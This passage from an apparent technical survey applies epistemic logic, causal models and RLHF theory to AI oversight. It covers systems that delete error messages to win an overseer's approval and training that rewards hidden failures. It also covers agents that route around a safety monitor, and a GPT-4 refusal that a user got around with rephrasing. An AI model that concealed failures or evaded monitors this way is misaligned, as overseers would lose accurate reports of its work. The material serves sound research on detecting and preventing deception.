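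A second agent, an auditor C, can consistently believe that the overseer is wrong about p, written B_C(B_O p ∧ ¬p), and the overseer can believe that he believes this. But while she believes p, she must then also believe that the auditor is mistaken. The audit therefore changes the outcome only if its evidence makes her give up p, or if a rule lets the auditor block an approval regardless of what she believes. In KD45 the auditor cannot doubt his own beliefs either, so someone else would have to doubt them.

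### When should a doubt override a belief?

A rule that lets the auditor block approvals assumes that his doubts deserve more weight than her beliefs. The same issue arises when an agent reviews its own work. KD45 allows the overseer to believe p while also believing that her evidence fails to justify p, because an unjustified belief may still be true. Philosophers call this combination *epistemic akrasia*. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) asks whether an AI agent in this state should always give up the belief, a rule he calls the *veto*.

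His argument rests on an invented example. An agent has reached 1,000 conclusions, and a usually reliable evaluator has warned that each one is defective, but 100 rest on sound reasoning. The agent keeps the conclusions that carry an internal signal, which is present for 95 of the sound ones and 45 of the others, so it keeps 140. A separate self-assessment, which has no access to this signal, classifies each conclusion as justified or not. It is right about 920 of the 1,000, but it rejects 101 of the 140 that the agent keeps, including 57 sound ones.

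The self-assessment is right 92% of the time overall, but wrong in most of the cases where the veto would make a difference. If the agent gains one point for keeping a sound conclusion and loses one for keeping an unsound one, the veto lowers its score from 50 to 37. The kept conclusions that the self-assessment rejects are still worth checking before anyone relies on them, since 44 of those 101 are unsound, compared with only one of the 39 it approves.

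Agolli proposes a principle called *Comparative Authority*. A negative self-assessment is a reason to examine a conclusion, but it should force the agent to withdraw the conclusion only if there is evidence, beyond the conflict itself, that doing so makes the agent better at telling sound reasoning from unsound. In another of his examples, an agent that audits a ledger finds the same identifier on two entries and infers that someone paid one invoice twice, but in that ledger unrelated entries can have the same identifier. The agent's negative self-assessment is correct in this case, and it should withdraw the conclusion. Training an agent so that its conclusions and self-assessments agree does not solve the problem, because the agent may simply learn to give a positive assessment to whatever conclusions it keeps.

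The same arithmetic applies to an auditor who reviews an overseer's approvals, but the result depends on giving wrong and correct approvals equal weight. With 57 sound and 44 unsound conclusions in dispute, the veto becomes the better policy once the harm from a wrong approval exceeds about 1.3 times the benefit of a correct one. The harm could easily be greater than that for a change that could damage a live system. It is also unknown whether real systems resemble the example. Studies have found internal signals in language models that track whether an answer is correct, but according to Agolli, none has yet measured a signal that tracks whether the reasoning was sound.

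### Sentences that refer to themselves

The overseer's trust in her own beliefs becomes more dangerous if she can reason about sentences that refer to themselves. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if a formal theory with enough arithmetic proves "if p is provable, then p", it also proves p. The theorem requires that the theory can encode its own sentences as numbers, and that provability satisfies counterparts of axioms K and 4 and of the rule that the overseer believes every theorem.

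The argument carries over to belief. Let s be a sentence equivalent to "if I believe s, then p", and suppose that the overseer believes B_O p → p. She can reason as follows:

1. If I believed s, I would believe "if I believe s, then p". By axiom 4, I would also believe that I believe s. So I would believe p.
2. If I believe p, then p is true. So if I believe s, then p is true.
3. That conclusion is s itself, so I believe s.
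4. Since I believe s, it follows from step 2 that p is true.

In KD45, the overseer believes B_O p → p for every p, including contradictions. That is, she believes that if she believes p, then p is true. If the language also had self-referential sentences of the kind used in Löb's theorem, she would believe everything, and axiom D, which requires her beliefs to be consistent, would fail.

The ordinary language of belief operators avoids this because it does not contain the sentence s. Each formula is built from shorter formulas, so none can refer to itself. The three-world model satisfies all the axioms, which shows that KD45 is consistent. But Perlis (1986) points out in *Self-Reference, Knowledge, Belief, and Modality* that operators are no safer than other treatments of belief once the language allows self-reference. English already allows it, so a system could include the sentence "You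 do not believe this sentence" in a report. That sentence is false if the overseer believes it and true if she doesn't.

Richmond Thomason's result of 1980 concerns belief as a *predicate of sentences*. An operator attaches directly to a formula, whereas a predicate applies to a sentence's name, in the way that "is long" does. Thomason assumed that an ideal believer:

- believes every logical truth;
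- believes whatever follows from her beliefs;
- believes that she believes whatever she does believe;
- believes every instance of "if I believe p, then p".

Thomason proved that if she also believes the axioms of Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory of addition and multiplication, then she believes every sentence. The arithmetic provides names for sentences and allows sentences to refer to themselves. The last assumption is the self-trust theorem, and an overseer in KD45 also meets the other three. The result does not affect formulas such as B_A B_O p, because their operators do not apply to names. It would affect someone who replaced the operators with a predicate in order to write "everything the overseer believes about this report is true" as a single sentence. That person would have to weaken some of Thomason's assumptions, and Perlis shows that consistent theories of this kind are possible.

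The Brandenburger–Keisler paradox, published in 2006, involves two agents who model each other. It uses the word *assumes* for an agent's strongest belief. The system assumes φ if the states it considers possible are exactly the states where φ is true, whereas for belief it is enough that φ is true at all of them. With the overseer and the system as the two agents, the paradoxical sentence is:

*The overseer believes that the system assumes that the overseer believes that the system's assumption is wrong.*

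*A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory* (2016) derives the contradiction from the question of whether the overseer believes that the system's assumption is wrong. If she does, the assumption, as she understands it, is correct. If she does not, it is incorrect, and she should believe that it is wrong.

*From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (Abramsky and Zvesper, 2010) gives a short proof. Let D be true of an overseer's state x if, in every state she considers possible for the system, the system does not consider x possible. Suppose that in x she believes that the system assumes D, meaning that it considers possible exactly the states where D is true. If D is true of x, then the system considers x possible in any state she considers possible for it, which contradicts D. If D is false of x, then in some state she considers possible for the system, the system considers x possible.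 Since the system considers only states where D is true, D must be true of x, which is again a contradiction.

The proof requires that the overseer consider at least one state of the system possible, which is axiom D of KD45. Yamada notes that it uses neither of the introspection axioms. It also needs "assumes" and the condition D, which the ordinary language of belief operators cannot express. Holliday and Pacuit argue that the same pattern of inference underlies this paradox, Thomason's paradox, and the sentence "Ann does not believe this sentence is true".

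The paradox therefore leaves every formula in the earlier sections intact, but it limits how complete a model of two agents can be. If the agents can describe each other in the full first-order language of the model, including negation, then the model leaves out at least one assumption that the language can describe. Brandenburger and Keisler also built a model without such gaps for a language without negation. An overseer who wants to plan for every assumption the system could make about her must restrict the language she uses to describe those assumptions.

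## What belief formulas cannot say: goals, causes and general policies

All the formulas so far describe what is true, and what two agents believe, at one world. The claim that a system "optimises what the overseer believes" is about what the system would choose across many situations, including some it has never encountered, so a formula that is true or false at a single world cannot express it.

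Suppose two systems have each installed software on a hundred machines. One pursues p ("the software is installed") and the other pursues B_O p. Every installation succeeded, every log was clean, and the overseer drew the right conclusion each time. All two hundred cases resemble w1, so p, B_A p, B_O p and B_A B_O p are true in each. On each system's next machine, the installation fails and the log shows an error. The system has time for one more action before the overseer reads the log.

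| Action | The software | The log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Stays broken | The system deletes the error message | B_O p ∧ ¬p |
| b | The system repairs it | The old error message remains | p ∧ ¬B_O p |

A system that pursues B_O p takes action a, and one that pursues p takes action b. This difference could not be predicted from their records, because in all the earlier cases the same action secured both p and B_O p.

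The choice is strong evidence of what the system pursues, but not proof. If the system thinks that deleting the message repairs the installation, then taking action a shows only that it misunderstands the machine. A system that pursues the overseer's belief over several weeks might take action b, because it expects her to run the software tomorrow. She also cannot mark the test from the log, since action a leaves her believing p, so whoever sets the test has to check the software separately.

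### Why belief formulas do not separate the two systems

Belief logic has a general property called *invariance under bisimulation*. A *bisimulation* pairs worlds, within one model or between two, in a way that meets two conditions:

- Paired worlds agree on every basic fact.
- If an agent has an arrow from either world of a pair, the same agent has an arrow from the other, and the two arrows end at worlds that are also paired.

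Paired worlds satisfy exactly the same belief formulas. A formula without belief operators depends only on the basic facts. A formula of depth 1 depends on the facts at the ends of the arrows, and those worlds are also paired. Each further nested belief operator adds one more arrow, which again leads to paired worlds.

For example, we can split w1 into two copies with the same basic facts, and let each of the overseer's arrows that ended at w1 end at both copies. This adds arrows but doesn't change the truth value of any belief formula. Suppose the system pursues p in one copy and B_O p in the other. If the list of basic facts omits the system's goal, every belief formula has the same truth value in both copies. Adding operators for announcements and other events does not help, because bisimilar situations remain bisimilar after the same action, as Achilleos (2026) observes in *An Undecidability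 Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*.

We could add the goal to the list as a basic fact g, "the system pursues the overseer's belief". The two copies would then differ only by a label. No axiom connects g to the choice between a and b, so g could be true in a model where the system always takes b. A useful addition has to connect the goal to what the system does.

### What a system can do and what it does

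Coalition Logic has an operator for what agents can achieve. The formula ⟨C⟩φ means that the group C can ensure φ. It is true if the members of C have a joint action after which φ holds, whatever everyone else does. With belief operators added, the system's position after the failed installation is:

*⟨A⟩p ∧ ⟨A⟩B_O p ∧ ¬⟨A⟩(p ∧ B_O p)*

The system can make the software work and can make the overseer believe that it works, but no single action does both. This describes the dilemma exactly, and it is true of both systems. Wang (2026) points out in *A Logic of Inability* that an agent may be able to ensure something and still not choose to. To record the choice, the model also needs a *policy*, a function that assigns an action to each situation the system can distinguish.

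Ability is still worth expressing, because an overseer is safer with a system that cannot deceive her, whatever its goals. But she has to choose the right formula. Suppose an agent can hide a fault in either of two files and the overseer has time to inspect only one. Whichever file the agent chooses, she might inspect it, so the agent cannot *ensure* that the fault escapes her, and ¬⟨A⟩(B_O p ∧ ¬p) is true. If both choose at random, she still misses the fault half the time. She wants the guarantee ⟨O⟩¬(B_O p ∧ ¬p), which means that she has an action that prevents the deception whatever the agent does. Wang warns against confusing these two kinds of formula.

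She may be able to secure that guarantee by taking options away from the system. In *On Angels and Demons*, Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann (2026) study logics in which one player permanently deletes or adds transitions in a model. In their example, a security engineer keeps a user out of an administrative module by removing the two transitions that lead there. Checking such formulas is PSPACE-complete when only one player changes the model, so it can be done with memory polynomial in the size of the input, but no known method is fast in every case.

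Alternating-time temporal logic extends ability to strategies of many steps, and its epistemic version adds knowledge. Checking whether a strategy for a knowledge goal exists takes time polynomial in the size of the model. But as Bolander (2017) explains in *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning*, the model can be very large because it has to list every state. If someone has to fetch n parcels and each is either at the post office or at home, there are at least 2ⁿ states, although the length of the shortest plan grows only in proportion to n.

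A belief about ability can also be less specific than a plan. The formula B_A⟨A⟩B_O p requires only that some suitable action exists at each world the system considers possible, and the action can differ between worlds. The system can therefore believe it can convince the overseer without having a particular action in mind.

### Planning for a fact and planning for a belief

Automated planning represents goals explicitly. *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems* (Bolander and Andersen, 2011) introduced a framework in which a planning task consists of an initial Kripke model, a set of actions that each turn one model into another, and a goal formula. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that makes the goal true. The two systems have the same initial model and actions, but they now differ formally in their goals. The first has the goal p, so it returns b as its plan, and the second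 has the goal B_O p, so it returns a.

Even an explicit goal may not determine which action the planner returns. Suppose a third action, c, repairs the software and produces an accurate new log. It achieves both goals, so the planner with the goal B_O p could return either a or c. If a takes one minute and c takes an hour, a planner that looks for the fastest plan will return a. Only c achieves the goal p ∧ B_O p.

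Goals can also contain nested beliefs. Aucher and Bolander, in *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning*, give the example of informing two agents of p so that neither knows that the other knows. The solution is to tell each of them privately.

This expressiveness has serious formal drawbacks. The table shows for which types of task an algorithm can always decide whether a plan exists. An action's *precondition* is what must be true for the action to occur.

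| Agents | Actions | Can an algorithm always decide? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, with axioms 4 and 5 | Change only beliefs | Yes | Aucher and Bolander |
| Three, or two with common knowledge in the goal | Can also change facts | No | Bolander and Andersen |
| Two or more | Change only beliefs | No | Aucher and Bolander |
| Two or more | Change only beliefs, with preconditions of depth at most 1 | No | Achilleos |
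| Any number | Preconditions and effects that mention only facts | Yes | Earlier work cited by Achilleos |

Bolander and Andersen's proof encodes a Turing machine as a planning task. One world represents each used cell of the machine's tape. The agents' arrows alternate along the tape, so each cell has a left and a right neighbour, and each action carries out one step of the machine. A plan exists exactly if the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it halts. Bolander and Andersen proved this for knowledge, but Aucher and Bolander's later proof covers every logic between K and S5, including KD45.

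Despite this result, a system can still search for a deceptive plan, one that leads to B_O p ∧ ¬p, by checking longer and longer plans. The search will eventually find such a plan if one exists, but may run forever if none does. An overseer has no general method for confirming that no such plan, of any length, exists.

In practice she can usually limit the question to plans of bounded length, because an agent takes a finite number of steps before someone reviews its work. The problem is decidable for such plans. It is also decidable if no two preconditions within an action can hold together, because the models then stop growing. The computation may still be slow. Bolander reports in *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning* that the problem is NP-complete, and so has no known fast general method, even when every action is a public announcement of a fact.

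### Quantifying over everything the overseer believes

A policy for reporting covers all statements, including ones that nobody has considered yet. Let e be the evidence the overseer will receive. "Whatever the overseer would believe, the system reports" becomes:

*∀q([!e]B_O q → S_A q)*

Here ∀q means "for every statement q", and [!e] means "after the announcement of e". The policy of reporting whatever the system itself believes is ∀q(B_A q → S_A q). A system's reports in training may fit both policies.

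Ordinary belief logic has no quantifier ∀q over propositions, so it can only list the instances of a general policy one at a time. That is enough for checking a report of ten sentences, but a list cannot express a belief about the policy itself, such as B_O ∀q(S_A q → B_A q), "the overseer believes that the system reports only what it believes". The quantifier ranges over sets of worlds rather than names of sentences, so it avoids the self-referential paradoxes of the previous section. It also allows the overseer's self-trust to be stated as a single theorem, B_O ∀q(B_O q → q).

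Whether the logic remains decidable with these quantifiers depends on the number of agents. It does with a single believer in KD45. Her arrows from the actual world and from every world she considers possible lead to the same set of worlds, so a quantified formula about her concerns only sets and can be decided by a standard procedure. For two agents, Aldo Antonelli and Richmond Thomason proved in 2002 that two S5 operators with these quantifiers have the strength of full second-order logic, which is undecidable.

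Quantifying over announcements, as in "some true announcement would convince her", can also lead to undecidability, the subject of *The Undecidability of Quantified Announcements* (2024). Quantifying over objects, such as the files in a project, is safer. *Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning* (2019) develops a logic of this kind that is decidable when the numbers of agents and objects are finite and fixed.

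Quantifiers over sets of worlds also break invariance under bisimulation. At the original w3, the overseer has only one arrow, so she has an opinion about everything. After we split w1 in two, some set of worlds contains one copy but not the other, and she has no opinion about whether the actual world is in that set. The formula "there is something on which she has no opinion" changes from false to true, but only because of the extra copy. Even quantified formulas have the same truth values in two models that are identical except for the system's unrecorded goal.

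### Common belief

A rule such as "no report means no errors" works best if the overseer and the system have a *common belief* that it is in force, meaning that both believe it, both believe that they both believe it, and so on without end. A proposition p is common belief at a world if p holds at every world reachable from it by following one or more arrows, whichever agents the arrows belong to.

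No finite nesting of belief operators is equivalent to common belief. Whether a formula of depth 5 is true depends only on worlds up to five arrows away. If p first fails at a world six arrows away, p is not common belief, but the failure does not affect whether the formula is true.

Bolander and Andersen show how agents can keep adding levels of belief about each other's beliefs without reaching common belief. One of three logicians notices that a car's lights are on, which means that its battery is flat. He can turn the lights off or tell one of the other two, here called Jay and Kay (letters in the original). Kay cannot know whether he told Jay or turned off the lights, and Jay cannot know whether he turned them off or told Kay. He tells Jay and then Kay. Kay works out that he had not turned the lights off earlier, so he must have told Jay. She now knows that Jay knows about the battery,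 but Jay does not know that she knows this. Each further pair of messages adds two levels, but the flat battery never becomes common knowledge. A single announcement to all three together would have made it common knowledge.

*Satisfiability* is the question of whether any model makes a formula true. With an operator for common belief, this question is still decidable but can take a lot of computation. According to *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015), satisfiability in KD45 is NP-complete for one agent, PSPACE-complete for two or more, and EXPTIME-complete for two or more with this operator. EXPTIME-complete problems provably require more than polynomial time in the worst case.

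### Causes and intentions

The definitions of lying use the intention operator I_A without analysing it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) notes that epistemic logics usually take intention as a primitive, and defines it instead with a causal test. An agent intended to cause an outcome by its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had the other action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

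In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway, but not if he were certain to get the money anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

The formal version uses a *structural causal influence model*, a graph whose variables stand for chance events, decisions and the agent's utility. Each variable other than a decision has a function that fixes its value from the variables with arrows into it and some background conditions, which have a probability distribution. Let π be the policy the agent follows and π′ an alternative. The agent intends a set of outcomes Y if it is a smallest set for which:

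*E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y held as it would be under π]*

E[U] is expected utility. The set must be as small as possible, which excludes side effects. The full definition also restricts Y to the background conditions in which the agent's choice matters, so an agent does not count as intending something that would have happened anyway.

We can apply this to a system that takes action a and receives a reward of 1 for approval and 0 otherwise. If we hold the overseer's belief fixed at B_O p, action b also earns 1, so the system intended B_O p. If we instead hold ¬p fixed, meaning the software is broken, b still earns 0, so the system did not intend ¬p. The overseer's being wrong is a side effect of the system getting her approval. Now consider a system whose utility depends on p and that takes b. If we hold p true, a is just as good, so this system intended p.

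A system that pursues approval can also intend p as a means. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the graph contains a path from its decision through the outcome to its utility. When reward depends only on the overseer's belief, any path from p to the reward must pass through that belief. If she runs the software before approving it, such a path exists and the system has a reason to repair the software. If she reads only a log that the system can edit, the system may make her believe p by editing the log, without repairing anything.

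An experimenter can run their behavioural version of the test without access to the agent's beliefs or utility, by guaranteeing an outcome and observing whether the agent changes its policy. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they placed a coin directly in front of the agent, it still continued to the end, so collecting the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, which suggests that it intended to get the coin. An overseer could similarly guarantee approval and see whether the system still repairs the software.

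The behavioural and formal versions agree if the agent's policy is optimal under every intervention and the agent changes policy only for a strictly better one. Real systems may not meet these conditions, and an intervention may change more than one thing. GPT-4 translated a French text on making an explosive when a user asked it to, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The extra sentence may have revealed what the text was about. This is more plausible than the naive reading of the test, that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Telling a system "your work is already approved" could likewise suggest that the work is unimportant or that someone is testing the system.

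Definitions of intention also differ. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) adapts an older definition, under which an agent intends to bring about an outcome only if no other possible outcome would be better for it. Ward and colleagues object to that requirement, using the example of a recommendation system that earns utility when a user keeps watching. The best outcome for the system may be that the user falls asleep with the app running. The older definition would then count that outcome as intended, although the system cannot influence it, but would not count the watching that the system causes.

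With a causal account of intention, deception becomes definable. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use structural causal games, which extend these models to several agents. A signaller S deceives a target T about φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

Belief here is also defined by behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

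In their war game, the signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It defends or retreats, and the target sees only this action before deciding whether to attack. The signaller gains 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for the action that suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. The target wants to attack only a weak signaller. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending but would get only 1 by retreating honestly, because the target would attack. When a weak signaller defends, the target wrongly believes that the signaller is strong, and all three conditions hold.

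The example also shows a weakness in the behavioural definition of belief. The signaller observes its own type but defends whatever that type is, so by this definition it has no belief about its type, even when it is strong. The third condition therefore does not distinguish a lie from a bluff, whereas B_A ¬φ would.

Sahbane and colleagues built a checker for this definition and used it to reject deceptive policies during training. The agent learned the best honest policy in both of their small games. An alternative method removed the signaller's influence on the target during training. It worked in the war game but failed in a game where the signaller could gain only by informing the target. The checker examined every possible setting of the game, which may be infeasible in larger games, and it needed a safe policy to start from.

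### What current model checkers can handle

A *model checker* takes a model and a formula and computes whether the formula is true. *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* (Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues, 2025) compares the complexity of this task for several kinds of logic. If the input is an ordinary Kripke model, checking a belief formula takes polynomial time, even with truthful public announcements. Checking is PSPACE-complete with the general events of dynamic epistemic logic, such as private announcements. If a formula can also refer to any number of repetitions of an action, Aucher and Bolander show that no algorithm can decide every case.

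The size of the model is often the main obstacle. Thirty independent yes-or-no facts produce more than a billion worlds. The checker SMCDEL avoids listing them by encoding the model in formulas. For the original installation example, let c mean "the log is clean". The law p → c leaves exactly the three worlds w1, w2 and w3, and one formula gives all the overseer's arrows:

*(c ↔ c′) ∧ (c′ → p′)*

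The primes mark facts at the world where the arrow ends. She considers only worlds with the log she sees, and if that log is clean, only worlds where the installation succeeded. In benchmarks, such encodings outperform explicit Kripke models. But in the worst case, checking even a plain belief formula on them is PSPACE-complete, because the compact input can represent exponentially many worlds.

Once someone has written the model, these tools could check every belief formula in the table of oversight failures, treating S_A p as a basic fact. Writing the model is likely to be harder. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to verify the plans of language-model agents. On one benchmark in the review, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a planning language had the right meaning. Dantas and colleagues rate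 the evidence for most of the field's main findings as very uncertain, so the exact figures may not generalise.

Of the additions in this section, oversight most needs actions and a causal test of intention. Without them, nobody can state the difference between a system that takes a and one that takes b. Planning is useful if the number of steps is limited. An overseer could give a planner the goal B_O p ∧ ¬p, and each plan it returned would show a way to mislead her, which she could block or use as a test. She doesn't need quantifiers over all statements if she checks a finite list of reports, and she needs common belief mainly when setting up reporting rules.

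Blocking individual actions is a weaker remedy if the system's goal stays the same. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

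## Graded belief and reward: when training favours looking good

A planner with the goal B_O p treats all plans that make the overseer believe p as equally good. In training on feedback, the strength of her belief also matters. An overseer who is fairly sure that the software works gives a higher rating than one who has serious doubts, and training pushes the system towards the higher rating. Lang and colleagues model this process. Their overseer still sees only a log, but the model represents her beliefs with probabilities instead of arrows, and the system maximises reward instead of pursuing a goal formula.

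### True return and apparent return

Let a *run* s be everything that happens while the system carries out a task. Its *true return* G(s) is the total reward over all its steps, according to the overseer's own values. She does not see s. She sees an observation o(s), such as a log, and has a probability distribution B(s′ | o) over the runs that could have produced it. The *apparent return* of s is the return she expects, given what she sees:

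*G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) × G(s′), summed over all runs s′*

Two runs that produce the same log have the same apparent return, however much their true returns differ. In this model, the overseer's probabilities need not be accurate or well founded.

When the overseer compares two observations, she usually picks the one with the higher expected return, and she does so more reliably the larger the difference. Standard RLHF assumes that she saw the runs themselves, and it infers differences in return from how often she chooses each one. Because her choices reflect the returns she expected, it recovers G_obs instead of G, apart from a constant that doesn't affect behaviour.

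Let J(π) be the average true return of the runs a policy π produces, and J_obs(π) their average apparent return. The developers want a policy that maximises J, but with enough comparisons RLHF favours one that maximises J_obs. Lang and colleagues prove this for *deterministic* observations, where the same events always leave the same log. They regard their rule for how the overseer chooses as generous to real people, and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

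J_obs equals J for a policy if the overseer knows exactly which policy produced the runs and how the environment works, and updates her probabilities by Bayes's rule. She still misjudges individual runs, but her overestimates and underestimates cancel out on average. Training makes it hard for her to know the policy, because it keeps changing it. An overseer who learned from experience that a clean log usually means success may be relying on how an earlier version of the system behaved.

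### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The overestimation error of a run, E⁺(s), is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error, E⁻(s), is the amount by which the apparent return falls short, or zero. Averaging these over the runs of a policy gives Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π). Lang and colleagues use the averages to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

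- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher Ē⁺ and a higher J_obs than the reference policy. The overseer overestimates it more, and it looks better to her.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower Ē⁻ and a lower J than the reference policy. The overseer underestimates it less, but it achieves less.

Better information can count as a failure when providing it takes up time needed for other work. Their example is a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning the next steps. If the student describes last week's work in detail for the whole hour, the advisor is better informed about it, but they have no time left to plan.

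Their main theorem is that whenever training on partial observations goes wrong, it leads to at least one of these failures. More precisely, if observations are deterministic, a trained policy that is optimal for J_obs but not for J shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that is optimal for J but not for J_obs.

The proof is short. For any run, the apparent return minus the true return equals E⁺ minus E⁻, since at most one of the two errors is above zero. Averaging over the runs of a policy gives:

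*J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π)*

The trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so the left-hand side is larger for it. The right-hand side must then be larger too, which requires a higher Ē⁺ or a lower Ē⁻. If Ē⁺ is higher, the trained policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because its J_obs is also higher. If Ē⁻ is lower, it meets the definition of overjustification, because its J is also lower.

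The theorem does not give the size of the errors, and real training rarely reaches an exact optimum. The theorem's condition for deception is also much weaker than the definitions in the earlier sections. A policy can show deceptive inflation without intending anything or having any beliefs about the overseer. It may suppress error messages only because runs with suppressed errors received more reward.

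An overseer's mistakes about a policy also do not show whether the policy is bad. In Lang and colleagues' example with four possible outcomes, the best outcome looks the same to the overseer as a disastrous one. Training therefore avoids the best outcome and selects the second best, which looks the same as a slightly worse one. The overseer ends up with the wrong policy even though she underestimates how good it is.

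### How suspicious the overseer has to be

In the paper's version of the installation example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics processors. After installing the drivers, it can stop, attempt the CUDA installation with normal logging, or attempt it with error messages suppressed. A successful installation leaves a message in the log whether or not errors are suppressed. A hidden failure looks as if the agent stopped after installing the drivers, whereas in the three-world version it looked like a success.

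The drivers are worth 1 and a successful CUDA installation is worth another 10. A failed installation is worth −5, or −(5 + r) if the agent hides the error, where r measures how much the overseer dislikes concealment. Her suspicion, h, is the probability she assigns to a hidden failure when the log mentions only the drivers. The table shows the results if the installation succeeds half the time, r is 1 and h is 50%.

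| After the drivers, the agent | J | J_obs | Average overestimation | Average underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Installs CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Installs CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Logging errors is the best policy, but RLHF selects the agent that hides them because hiding them looks better to the overseer. This agent's J_obs is 1 higher than the honest agent's, and the overseer's average overestimation of its return is 1.5 instead of 0, which makes this a case of deceptive inflation.

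The two installing policies look the same when the installation succeeds, so only the failures matter. A logged failure has a return of 1 − 5 = −4. A silent log has an apparent return of 1 − h(5 + r), because the overseer thinks that a failure costing 5 + r may lie behind it. Hiding errors stops paying when the silent log looks worse than the logged failure:

*h > 5 / (5 + r)*

The threshold is about 83% when r is 1, 50% when r is 5, and 20% when r is 20. It does not depend on the chance of a successful installation. In simulations with an artificial overseer, the trained agent switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where this formula predicted.

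The threshold shows that whether B_O p is true does not settle what the overseer's feedback rewards. That also depends on how confident she is and how much she would mind being wrong, which an all-or-nothing belief operator leaves out. Suppose she is 80% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. Most people would say she believes the agent is hiding something. But she still gives the silent log an apparent return of 1 − 0.8 × 6 = −3.8, which is better than the −4 she gives an honest report of failure, so her feedback trains the agent to hide errors.

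A more suspicious overseer can also make the agent's behaviour worse. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the best policy is to stop after the drivers, with a return of 1. If the overseer's suspicion is 90%, she reads the resulting log as a probable cover-up, and the apparent return is −4.4. Attempting the installation and logging the likely failure has a true and apparent return of −2.5. RLHF then selects for overjustification, in which the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail in order to show that it has nothing to hide.

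Less suspicion does not help either, because the agent then goes back to hiding errors. An attempt with hidden errors always looks better than stopping, because a failure leaves the same log as stopping would and a success is visible. When the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion leads RLHF to the best policy.

A second example is closer to the three-world version. The agent has to install Python and then NumPy, a Python library, and by default the log records only errors. A quiet log can therefore mean that NumPy was installed successfully or that the agent never tried. Suppose the installation has a 50% chance of success and a long log carries a small penalty. The best policy is to install NumPy with default logging, but the agent doesn't learn it whether the overseer gives a quiet success more or less than a 30% probability. Above 30%, she trains the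 agent to skip the installation and let her assume that it worked. Below 30%, she trains it to produce the long log, which she would rather not read.

An overseer also cannot always solve the problem by changing how she compares results. If the best action and a worse one leave the same evidence, her choices cannot favour one over the other. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which the best action also carries a small risk of a third, visibly different outcome. Here, no preference between the two observations makes the best action optimal. If she favours the shared evidence, training selects the worse action because it produces that evidence every time, and if she favours the third outcome, training selects another action that leads to it more often.

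### When developers know exactly what the overseer believes

So far, the learning algorithm has assumed that the overseer saw everything. Suppose it instead had an exact model of what she would believe after each observation. When she prefers a log with no error message to one with an accurate error message, the algorithm could infer that she thought the first log showed a harmless stop. It could then attribute her approval to stopping rather than to the hidden failure.

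Often this is still not enough to determine her values, because each rating is an average over the runs she considers possible, and different sets of values can have the same averages. After a successful CUDA installation, for example, the log is the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Suppose she considers the two cases equally likely and values each success at 10. Values of 30 for success with suppression and −10 for success without it would also average 10, so she would make the same choices. An algorithm that inferred those values would train the agent to suppress errors.

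Lang and colleagues describe all such cases with linear algebra. Let **B** be a matrix with a row for each observation and a column for each run, whose entries are the overseer's probabilities. Multiplying **B** by a list of returns gives the return she expects after each observation. The *kernel* of **B**, written ker **B**, contains every change to the returns that leaves all these expectations as they were. Not every such change is possible, because a run's return has to be the sum of the rewards for its steps. Let **Γ** be the matrix that turns rewards into returns, and let its *image*, im **Γ**, be the set of returns that can arise in this way. The remaining uncertainty about G, apart from a constant, is:

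*ker **B** ∩ im **Γ***

They call this the *ambiguity*. Her choices determine G if the ambiguity contains only zero. Otherwise, no amount of further feedback of the same kind will determine G.

The restriction to im **Γ** can remove the ambiguity even when the overseer cannot tell two runs apart. In the NumPy example, she cannot distinguish a quiet success from a run in which the agent stopped after Python. But the rewards for the steps in the stopped run also appear in other runs, which she can identify. The algorithm can work out the value of stopping from those runs, and then use her average rating for the quiet log to work out the value of a quiet success.

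Lang and colleagues tested the idea in four settings, two from each example, using an artificial overseer whose beliefs and choice probabilities they specified exactly. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of them. An algorithm that took the overseer's beliefs into account found it in three. In the fourth, a CUDA setting, it still learned to hide errors because of the ambiguity. The theory predicted ambiguity in the other CUDA setting too, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck, so only the two NumPy results support the method.

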